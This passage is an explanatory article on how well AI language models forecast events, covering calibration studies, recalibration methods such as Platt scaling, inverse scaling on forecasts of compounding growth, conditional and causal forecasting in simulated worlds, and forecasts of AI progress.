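Claude mostly followed the instructions, so its individual probabilities are worth examining. It gave 20 events a chance above 90%, averaging 95%, and 14 of them happened. If each had really had a 95% chance, 14 or fewer would happen only about once in 3,000 tries. It also gave 36 events a chance below 10%, and seven of them happened. Claude's forecasts were therefore too extreme at both ends, even though its average confidence was about right. Its calibration error of 0.120 overstates the problem, because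 a perfectly calibrated forecaster making the same 300 forecasts would show an error of about 0.06 by chance.

### Live forecasts with news and market prices

Prophet Arena, the live benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, is much larger. Its 23 models forecast 1,367 Kalshi events before they resolved, and most events contained many yes-or-no questions. Every model received the same news summaries and current market prices.

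| Forecaster | Calibration error | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok-4 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.197 |
| Market price | 0.069 | 0.187 |

The strong models typically had errors of 0.05 or less, and the weaker ones between 0.06 and 0.2. Much of the difference between the best- and worst-calibrated models came from forecasts below 10% or above 90%, where OpenAI's o3 was almost always right. But Llama 4 Scout was slightly better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though its forecasts were clearly less accurate overall. The models differ in both size and post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

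Some of these models' calibration could have come from the market prices, but not all of it, because the best models were better calibrated than the prices. However, sport made up 76% of the events, and a client with a question about regulation or a competitor's plans will rarely have a market price to give the model.

Results from 2026 are less favorable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models tested on resolved Metaculus questions all overstated how likely events were when they gave probabilities between 30% and 70%. Events that a model rated at about 50% typically happened less than half the time. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had a calibration error of 0.110 on questions about the news when it saw articles but no market prices.

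### Does more reasoning reduce overconfidence?

The three most overconfident models in the corrected KalshiBench figures are all ones Nel lists as having extra reasoning. This is weak evidence that extra reasoning makes models more overconfident, because the five models come from five companies and Nel didn't test any of them at two reasoning settings.

Comparing the same models with and without reasoning is more informative, and the results are mixed. *CHAIN* (2026), which introduces a forecasting method, compares plain prompts with prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning lowered the average calibration error from 0.18 to 0.16 in one set of tests and raised it from 0.14 to 0.16 in another. In Metaculus's spring contest, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each scored two to three points better with more reasoning. The contest's logarithmic score heavily penalises confident mistakes,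 so the extra reasoning probably didn't worsen overconfidence enough to cancel its benefits, though calibration may have improved or worsened.

Reasoning may also do little to change a model's confidence. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer before it had reasoned, and its confidence was already largely settled. Reasoning improved its accuracy only a little. Larger models may behave differently.

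Reading a model's explanation can't replace checking its past forecasts against what happened. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt of a smaller model from the same family and looked at the cases where this changed the forecast most. In 23% of those cases, the written reasoning did not change to match.

### Training models on forecasts

If post-training can damage calibration, a different kind of post-training should be able to improve it. Turtel and colleagues, including Tetlock and Satopää, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events that had already resolved. The model saw only articles from before the forecast date. It made eight attempts at each question, and training made it more likely to reason as it had in attempts that scored above average.

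Training with a logarithmic score cut the model's calibration error on 965 new questions from 0.110 to 0.043 and its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 on the 0-to-1 scale. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.204. If the gap between forecast probability and observed frequency were the same size in every bin, calibration would account for about half of the improvement in Brier score, since 0.110² − 0.043² is about 0.010. Discrimination improved less. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the original model rated the first as more likely 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the trained model.

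The choice of training score affected calibration. The researchers tried five scores, including the Brier score. All were strictly proper, but a version trained with a score that concentrates on forecasts near 50% still had a calibration error of 0.095. These results come from one model and one set of questions, and the main comparison used a single training run for each score.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 52,000 questions they generated from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The news questions needed a name or place as the answer, as in the paper's example of who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. That example was not used in training, which covered events only up to April 2025. The model gave an answer and estimated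 the probability that the answer was right.

Rewarding the model only for correct answers led to such poor calibration that it would have scored better by always reporting zero confidence. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the two rewards cut this to 4% and gave the best results.

The trained model was better calibrated on 302 new forecasting questions and on three benchmarks unrelated to the future, one of factual questions and two of exam-style problems. So it had learned something general about when to be confident. But in a separate experiment, training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The full training also improved the model's results on most other tests of logic but made it less consistent when it gave separate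 probabilities for an event and its opposite. A client can check this consistency in a minute by asking for both probabilities, which should add up to 100%.

### Checking and repairing a model's probabilities

A client who can't retrain a model can still correct its probabilities. The first step is to collect its past forecasts on live questions, sort them into bins and compare each bin with what happened. Suppose that events given a 90% chance happen 70% of the time. On the 0-to-1 scale, those forecasts have an average Brier score of

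0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25,

which is no better than always saying 50%. Saying 70% would have scored 0.21, so the miscalibration adds 0.04, the square of the 20-point gap. If a fifth of the model's forecasts fall in this bin, it adds 0.008 to the overall score.

The simplest correction is to replace each forecast with the frequency observed in its bin, so that every 90% becomes 70%, for example. This takes a lot of data, because even 80 forecasts in one bin estimate the true frequency only to within about 10 percentage points either way. In Claude's KalshiBench record, this correction would cut the Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.207. On new questions the gain would probably be only about 0.006, because some of the observed frequencies are off by chance.

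With a few hundred forecasts or fewer, it is safer to estimate two numbers for the whole scale than ten separate corrections. Platt scaling does this by converting each probability to odds and applying

new odds = A × (old odds)^b.

A value of b below 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. A value of A below 1 lowers every forecast, which helps when a model overestimates the chance of change. A computer picks the values that would have given the best scores on past questions. If A is 1 and a forecast of 90% should become 70%, b is 0.39, and other forecasts change as follows.

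| Model's forecast | Repaired forecast |
|---|---|
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 99% | 86% |

Recalibration leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination, but strong systems still use it. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a leading ForecastBench system that applies a form of Platt scaling, and Metaculus reports that most of its winning bot makers adjust their forecasts afterwards and cap the most extreme ones. It is still unclear whether recalibration works as well as training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for a comparison that gives both methods the same data, model and computing budget.

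### Why a repair can fail on new questions

Recalibrating forecasts corrects their average error on the questions used to calculate the correction, but it can make forecasts on some topics worse. Suppose half of a model's 90% forecasts concern sport, where 85% of the events happen, and half concern politics, where 55% do. Overall, 70% happen, so the client adjusts the 90% forecasts to 70%. If the client then asks only about sport, the adjusted forecasts are 15 points too low, while the original ones were only 5 points too high. The adjustment therefore raises the calibration penalty from 0.0025 to 0.0225.

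*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that leading models were underconfident when they judged whether evidence supported a scientific claim, so correcting for overconfidence by pulling their probabilities towards 50% would have made those probabilities worse. Telling the models that half of the claims were true made them slightly better calibrated but worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

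Calibration learned in training can also fail to carry over to other kinds of questions. In *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model became well calibrated on maths problems but remained poorly calibrated on factual questions. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained did better on unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because its training questions covered many more subjects.

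Forecasts about a model's own work can be further off than any of these. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model for the chance that it could settle each of 87 mathematical conjectures, then had it try. Its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, and forecasting 10% every time would have earned a better score of 0.092. The model tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it later settled, so its forecasts contained some information. But a correction of 20 points, learned from questions about world events, would have left most of the error.

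A client should keep a separate record for each kind of question and test any correction to the model's probabilities on forecasts that weren't used to set it. A new model version, a different reasoning setting or a rewritten prompt can change how confident the answers are, so the client should retest the correction after any of these changes.

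## Checking forecasts of growth that may reverse

Some clients need a forecast of a number, such as how many people will be ill in March or what a house will be worth in three years. A yes-or-no probability is little help to them, even if it is well calibrated. If the number is growing faster and faster and may suddenly fall, the most capable model can be the wrong choice. In May 2026, Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of outcomes for such numbers.

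Researchers call this pattern inverse scaling, and it is unusual enough that a public contest once offered prize money for examples. *Inverse Scaling* presents evidence from 11 datasets that the contest collected, and suggests that one cause is that language models tend to repeat memorised text instead of following instructions. In forecasting, the cause seems instead to be that more capable models are better at detecting growth, and some of them then extend it much too far.

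### Scoring a range of outcomes

For an uncertain number, a forecaster can give quantiles, as in the Forecasting Proficiency Test: the outcome should have a 90% chance of being below the 90th percentile, for example. Each quantile gets a score called the pinball loss. If τ is the quantile's level (0.9 for the 90th percentile), the loss is

τ × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher than the forecast,

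(1 − τ) × (forecast − outcome) if it is lower.

This scoring rewards honest forecasts. Raising a 90th percentile by one unit increases the penalty by 0.1 if the outcome is lower and reduces it by 0.9 if the outcome is higher. Raising it therefore reduces the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome is above 10%, which is the case until the forecast reaches the true 90th percentile.

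Suppose two models forecast the number of cases in an outbreak, and the final count is 1,200. Model A gave a 70% chance that the count would exceed 1,000, and model B gave 90%. B has the better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale, even though its full forecast allowed for explosive growth.

| Percentile | A's forecast | A's loss | B's forecast | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
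| 10th | 600 | 60 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 25th | 900 | 75 | 2,500 | 975 |
| 50th | 1,400 | 100 | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| 75th | 2,100 | 225 | 12,000 | 2,700 |
| 90th | 3,000 | 180 | 20,000 | 1,880 |
| **Average** | | **128** | | **1,595** |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range. It is twice the pinball loss averaged over every possible percentile, so it is very roughly 260 for A and 3,200 for B. It also equals the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold (above 1 case, above 2 cases and so on). B has a better Brier score than A at a threshold of 1,000 but a worse one at each of the thousands of thresholds above 1,200.

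The right score depends on the decision. A hospital that will open an extra ward if cases pass 1,000 needs only the probability that they will, and B's was better. A hospital that buys one test kit per expected case, and wants only a 10% risk of running out, needs the 90th percentile. B's 90th percentile would have left it with 18,800 unused kits.

A single outcome can't show which model is better, though. If cases had reached 25,000, the Brier scores would be the same, but the loss on the 90th percentile would be 19,800 for A and 4,500 for B. Compared with B's value, A's lower value reduces the loss by 1,700 when the outbreak fades and adds 15,300 to it when cases reach 25,000, so it is the better choice only if the chance of the larger outbreak is below 10%. Scoring only outbreaks that faded will favour A whatever the true odds were.

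### The strategy game

The researchers first found inverse scaling in an early version of ForecastBench-Sim, which used only Freeciv, a Civilization-style game. Computer players run several rival civilizations, and the benchmark stops each game at turn 60. A model then reads a text report of about 300 lines and forecasts values up to 210 turns ahead. The report includes the history of each civilization's treasury and territory, along with a log of events such as new cities and changes of government. In the version that Lee and colleagues described in June, nine models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so the reports were easy to read.

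Across 28 models, the rank correlation between general capability and accuracy, measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), fell from +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. The chance that the more capable of two random models forecasts more accurately therefore fell from about 73% to 36%. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models still tended to do better, with a correlation of +0.45.

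For the four quantities most likely to fall, the researchers converted the numerical forecasts into yes-or-no probabilities. For the same forecasts, the correlation with capability was +0.50 by the Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS, so the change of question format doesn't explain the difference.

Those four quantities were treasury, territory, population and number of cities. At the longest horizon, all four had negative correlations, while the correlations were positive for overall score and for technologies known, which can't fall. Only the treasury result was significant alone (−0.46), and treasuries are an extreme case, since 91% fell by more than 40% from their peak. The correlation for the other three was −0.26, which could be chance. The interval for the full result, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero. But the correlation stayed negative when the researchers dropped any one company's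 models, and when they kept only one model from each family.

### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics. In each, cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The models received 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 more days. For comparison, they forecast series that rose in a straight line and then dropped.

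| Series | Longest forecast | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | 210 days | +0.61 | 0.30 to 0.82 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| COVID-19, 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
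| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Recent US influenza | full season | +0.14 | not significant |

In the straight-line series, the correlation was still positive (+0.70) when the drop was permanent, so a sudden drop is not enough to cause inverse scaling. Compounding makes the difference, because a model that estimates the growth rate correctly but extends it for too long makes a much larger error when growth compounds. A series that rises by the same amount every day for 60 days reaches only 4.5 times its current level if the line continues for another 210. One that grows 10% a day would multiply by about 17 in 30 days and by nearly 500 million in 210.

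The researchers didn't test accelerating growth that continues, because they expected to find no effect. This is unfortunate, since more capable models would probably have forecast such series well, as they did at short range. The comparison would have shown how much of the models' poor result came from testing them only on growth that ended.

The same problem affects three of the real datasets. The researchers chose COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation because a reversal had already happened, and they acknowledge that this leaves unknown how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues warn in the November version of ForecastBench-Sim that scoring only the cases where an extreme event occurred rewards forecasters who overstate its probability. The housing series stopped in December 2005, just before US prices collapsed, so a model that always predicted a crash would have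 looked very accurate.

The measles data are better evidence, because the researchers used all 35 seasons before the vaccine and 1,339 series from individual states. Greater capability improved forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64), made no difference at about eight weeks and made forecasts worse from 12 weeks on. There was still some selection, because the researchers left out small outbreaks and used the complete season to choose a starting point before the peak for each forecast.

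Forecasts of influenza, which also rises and falls, showed no inverse scaling. The researchers attribute this to milder growth, since even the most explosive historical epidemics overshot by a factor of only about three. The result fits their explanation, but the historical test included only seven models and could easily have missed an effect.

### Rare but enormous overshoots

The forecasts went wrong mainly at the top of the range. In the strategy game, the correlation between capability and accuracy on the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. The more capable models gave wider ranges, mostly because their upper values were higher.

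*Is Capability a Liability?* argues that these high values hurt the models' accuracy most in routine cases, where the outcome stays near the median forecast. The measles results in its appendix make this doubtful. At 16 weeks, cases exceeded the median forecast about 90% of the time. They exceeded the 90th percentile 79% of the time, when they should have done so only 10% of the time. Most forecasts were far too low, so raising the upper values was usually an improvement, and the more capable models' 90th percentiles were better calibrated.

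A few enormous overshoots are a more likely reason for the poor averages. Suppose an outbreak ends at 1,000 cases. A 90th percentile of 500 gets a penalty of 450, but a 90th percentile of one million gets a penalty of 99,900, as much as 222 of the smaller misses. Several models, including o4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, had average errors of more than 100,000 cases on the measles series, which is hard to explain without such overshoots.

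The measles results for individual thresholds support this. The researchers tested nine thresholds, ranging from a case count that 90% of outcomes exceeded to one that only 10% exceeded. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine, so the damage must come mostly from thresholds far above the usual outcomes. A more capable model is therefore still the better choice for forecasting whether cases will pass a realistic level, but it is risky to use its upper quantiles without checking them.

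### Size and post-training

Capable models tend to be larger, newer and more heavily trained, so a comparison across companies can't show which of these traits causes the overshoots. The researchers therefore compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after post-training. Each version continued 100 artificial epidemic series, written as plain strings of numbers, ten times each. The table gives the CRPS at 210 days; lower scores are better. The trimmed average leaves out the best and worst 10% of series.

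| Version | Median series | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion, post-trained | 23,000 | 36,000 trillion |

Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them much worse than either alone. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the median error but made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the series. In the larger model, it raised the median error and made the error at least ten times larger on 63% of the series. On linear growth without a drop, the four versions scored almost the same.

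This is good evidence that the effect isn't just a difference between companies, but it comes from one family of models from 2024. The test also used raw number strings because base models don't reliably follow instructions. This format may have put the post-trained versions at a disadvantage, since they are trained to work in conversation.

The forecasts with the largest errors are also physically impossible. The artificial populations had at most a million people, so no epidemic could have produced 36,000 trillion cases. The models weren't given the population size, but a client who has that number can reject such a forecast.

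### Does it help to name the subject?

Most of these tests did not state what the numbers measured. Adding the sentence "the current trend may or may not continue" made no clear difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation and helped only somewhat for housing. Naming the subject had a larger effect for COVID-19 and housing. Giving the country and start date changed the correlation for COVID-19 from −0.49 to +0.39, and naming the city roughly cancelled the inverse scaling for house prices, but naming the episode made no difference for hyperinflation.

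The models knew about the hyperinflations. When the researchers asked four models what was happening in each country at the time, 46 of 48 answers correctly identified the inflationary crisis. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

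The researchers do not explain the contrast, but one possible explanation is memory. Daily COVID-19 figures were widely published online, so a model that can identify the country and date may partly recall what happened next, and more capable models would recall it better. In that case, the improvement gives a client little evidence about how well models will forecast the next epidemic. Monthly price indices for 1980s Brazil are much more obscure. Also, a forecaster who recognises an epidemic knows that it must peak, whereas one who recognises hyperinflation knows that prices will soar but not when they will stop.

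In a second measles test, the researchers avoided the memory problem by telling the models only that the series showed a communicable disease, without naming the disease, state or year. At 20 weeks, the correlation rose from −0.50 to −0.08, so context can help even when it doesn't reveal the answer.

### Reasoning and newer models

In the tests on epidemics, house prices and inflation, nearly all the models ran with minimal reasoning, which is not how a client would use them for an important forecast. The researchers also gave three leading models extended reasoning on 300 measles series. The models' errors at 16 and 20 weeks were several hundred cases, and extended reasoning changed them by at most 22. In the strategy game, the correlation was even more negative (−0.56) among the 11 models that reasoned by default, though with so few models this could be chance. Reasoning does not seem to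 fix the problem reliably, but nobody has repeated all the tests with it switched on.

The most capable model in the May study was Claude Opus 4.6, so the study covers nothing released after spring 2026. It cites earlier work by Wei and colleagues showing that many cases of inverse scaling disappear as models grow further. In November, Lee and colleagues at the same institute ran the closest thing to a replication, testing 24 models, including several newer than any in the May study, on a rebuilt ForecastBench-Sim. More capable models gave better numerical forecasts in both the strategy game (+0.59) and simulated epidemics (+0.75). In the game this held at every horizon up to 150 turns, where the May study had found −0.36.

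The November results don't show that newer models have solved the problem, because several of the 24 models had also been in the May study and the questions had changed. About four-fifths of the new game questions are about totals that can only grow, such as cities captured or technologies known, and the May study had found no inverse scaling for technologies either. The epidemic questions gave the population (5,000 people), the transmission rate and the length of infection, so a model could work out when growth would slow, and no sensible forecast could be wrong by millions. The November paper doesn't cite the May one or explain why the results differ.

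The November study confirms that the models' upper values are usually too low. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile at most a quarter of the time, but they exceeded it 56% of the time in the strategy game at 150 turns and 82% of the time for measles at 20 weeks. All 28 models in the measles test set it too low. On a smaller matched set, telling the models that the numbers were measles cases raised the share of outcomes above the 75th percentile from 86% to 92%. Such a label probably discourages extreme extrapolation, which prevents the worst overestimates but makes upper values slightly more likely to be too low.

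### Getting a safer growth forecast

A client should tell the model what the numbers measure, their units and what limits them, such as the population of a region or the size of a market. The client should then compare the forecast with a simple rule. In the November epidemics, textbook equations that used only figures printed in the prompt beat 17 of the 24 models. In the strategy game, a rule that added the typical change in other games to the current value had about a sixth of the best model's error. The models hadn't seen those other games, so the comparison favored the rule, but a client can often look up how far similar booms went and how they ended.

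It also helps to ask separately how likely the growth is to continue, because the upper quantiles can depend almost entirely on that probability. Suppose cases will stay below 3,000 if growth stops, and are as likely to end above 20,000 as below it if growth continues. The 90th percentile is then 20,000 if growth has a 20% chance of continuing, but below 3,000 if it has a 5% chance. A client who sees only the final range can't tell which probability the forecaster used.

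Models may answer that separate question with too high a probability if the event is rare. In the city game, Lee and colleagues asked about events with an average true chance of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. In a test with eight models, the forecasts were about 15 percentage points too high when each prompt contained one question and 7 points too high when it contained 50. Copying caused part of the error. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65%, the sample value in the instructions, on about a quarter of the single-question prompts. A client should therefore leave sample numbers out of the prompt and ask about several possible events together.

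One absurd forecast can dominate the average error of a model's past growth forecasts, so the client should also count how often outcomes exceeded the forecast's 75th percentile and look at the single worst miss. If the model's upper values are consistently too low, its ranges should be wider. If its forecasts are usually reasonable but occasionally wrong by a factor of a thousand, they need a firm ceiling, and someone should read each one before acting on it.

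## Deciding how far to trust strategic advice from AI

A good forecasting record shows that an adviser can estimate how likely events are. A client who has to act also needs to know how each action would change those chances, and estimating that is a separate skill. Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI system whether to pay for a backup supplier in case its main one fails. The advice has five parts, and a forecasting record tests only the first well.

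| Part of the advice | The manufacturer's question | Does a forecasting record test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | Will the main supplier fail this year? | Yes, for similar questions |
| Forecasting under each option | How likely is a production halt with a backup, and without one? | Rarely |
| Telling cause from coincidence | Does a backup prevent halts, or do companies that buy one differ in other ways? | No |
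| Choosing options and goals | Would it be better to hold more stock? | No |
| Reporting candidly | Has the adviser left out a serious risk? | No |

Contests rarely test forecasts of what would happen under each option, because only one option gets chosen. If the manufacturer buys the backup, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. The organisers also supply the questions, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists "formulating the right questions" among the skills that the benchmark leaves out. A model could give an excellent forecast of the supplier's failure without suggesting that the manufacturer hold more stock.

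### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of an event Y given that another event X happens first, written P(Y | X). The manufacturer wants a causal forecast, the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, written P(Y | do(X)). Alexander explains the difference with an election. The Democrats might win in 2026 because the economy is already bad, and it might stay bad into 2027. "If the Democrats win, the economy is more likely to be bad" would then be an accurate conditional forecast, even if voting for them did the economy no harm.

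The same thing can happen with suppliers. In this invented industry, half the companies have an unreliable main supplier, and those companies are much more likely to pay for a backup.

| Main supplier | Share that buys a backup | Chance of a halt without a backup | Chance of a halt with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaky | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Solid | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| **All companies, as observed** | **50%** | **14%** | **18.5%** |

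A backup supplier makes a production halt less likely whether or not a company's main supplier is shaky. But production halts at 18.5% of the companies with a backup and only 14% of those without one, because most companies that bought a backup already had a shaky supplier. An AI system that gives those two figures as conditional forecasts is perfectly calibrated. But a client with a shaky supplier who takes them as the effect of having a backup will turn down one that would have cut the risk of a halt from 50% to 20%.

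The remedy in this example is to ask separately about companies with shaky suppliers and companies with solid ones. Alexander reports that forecasting researchers suggest the same approach for AI systems, with many more background factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but feasible for a machine. The method works only if the list includes the factors that matter. At least one company already tries something like it, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

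People already use conditional forecasts for serious questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, human forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With two safeguards in place, their estimates fell close to the baseline in both scenarios. At most one of these scenarios will happen, so most of the forecasts can never be scored.

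The Forecasting Research Institute now also collects such forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four models, chosen for their high scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would grow faster than it expected, the figure rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. This conditional forecast doesn't show how much a government would reduce the risk by slowing AI down, because faster progress might come with other changes, such as fiercer competition between companies.

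### Tests in simulated worlds

About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the institute tested AI models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. He describes a strange misunderstanding, as if the models hadn't fully grasped what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to think AI still trails top superforecasters on these questions but expect it to improve gradually. He gives no figures for the gap.

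The institute's published evidence comes from the strategy game in ForecastBench-Sim, where replaying each game 1,000 times gives the true probabilities. If a civilization loses a war in 400 of those replays and goes bankrupt in 100 of those 400, its true chance of going bankrupt if it loses a war is 25%.

Lee and colleagues asked 24 models for a forecast, told them one true fact about the later game, and asked them to revise the forecast. The score was the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, so a perfect score was zero.

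| Forecast of the 400 conditional questions | Average score | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Models, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 |
| True overall probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 |

No model beat the base rate. On average, learning a new fact did not improve the models' forecasts, and it made them clearly worse when the fact concerned the same data series as the question. On the 185 questions where the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount. So an AI system's view that an option raises or lowers a risk may deserve some trust even when its estimate of how large the change is does not.

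The conditional format probably doesn't explain most of the error. As the last row of the table shows, someone who knew the true overall probabilities and ignored the new facts would have been off by only about 12 points. The models went wrong mostly by misjudging the game itself, and they were also less accurate than base rates on ordinary questions about it. The result is still discouraging for strategic advice, which often concerns rivals in an unfamiliar situation.

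The researchers can also test causal forecasts directly by changing a saved game and playing it forward. In the June version, Lee and colleagues switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave the civilization 500 gold. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better) was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one. With the switch to a republic, it was 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues also report a positive average "intervention gain" for all nine models tested, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.360 score, and they describe these tests as demonstrations.

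The models made better causal forecasts in the November version, which used simulated epidemics. They learned from one added sentence that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a simple rule that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better (a correlation of 0.67). But textbook equations already predict these epidemics well, and a manufacturer deciding about a supplier has no such equations. The game's rivals also follow fixed rules, and according to the June paper, skill against them may not carry over to human opponents who adapt.

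### Forecasts of AI progress

Anyone planning around AI needs to know how fast it will improve, and good general forecasters have repeatedly predicted this badly. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. On 8 September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026).

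One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. It should still change a client's mind somewhat. Suppose a client is 90% sure that these forecasters are well calibrated on AI, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the events they rate at 5% actually happen half the time. After the event, the client's confidence in them should be

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.47.

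Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that it worked well to assume that whatever these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months, but he chose this rule after the results were known, so it was bound to fit them. He had also underestimated progress himself.

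Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an unusually precise example. In January she forecast how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, the best AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. By early March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, more than half of the doublings she had expected in the whole year. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

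*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, erred in the other direction by predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks also exaggerate what AI can do at work. He found that extrapolating from benchmarks gave a length for the research tasks AI can complete 80% of the time that was 33 times the actual figure inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure inside Google. A client therefore needs to know whether a forecast concerns benchmark results or useful work, because a forecast for a given year can look too slow by one measure and too fast by the other.

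Superforecasters also aren't always the least accurate group at predicting AI progress. In a survey published in February 2026 and quoted by Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2033. By July the best AI systems had roughly matched that score, so the superforecasters' prediction looks closest so far.

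Alexander notes that some experts doubt AI is a special case. The missed forecasts are far from independent, because one year of unexpectedly fast progress makes dozens of them wrong together. Even so, generalists are wrong about AI often enough that a client shouldn't assume a good record on elections and wars will carry over to it. The client should ask for a record on the same subject, over a similar period.

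### Experiments on AI advice

Researchers have also tested whether people do better with AI advice, which is closer to what a client wants to know. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) describes a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half received business advice from GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the rest a standard business guide. On average, the AI made no difference to revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while struggling owners did 8 to 10% worse.

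The first version suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. Stronger owners may also be better at ignoring bad suggestions. Either way, access to the same adviser helped some people and hurt others, and no one could have predicted this from GPT-4's forecasting scores. Today's models are much better, so these effect sizes are out of date, but a client who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones still has reason to be careful.

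In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested the narrower skill of picking successful projects. AI models ranked 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise, while fundraising was still under way. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking. The correlations for 346 managers and three trained investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45.

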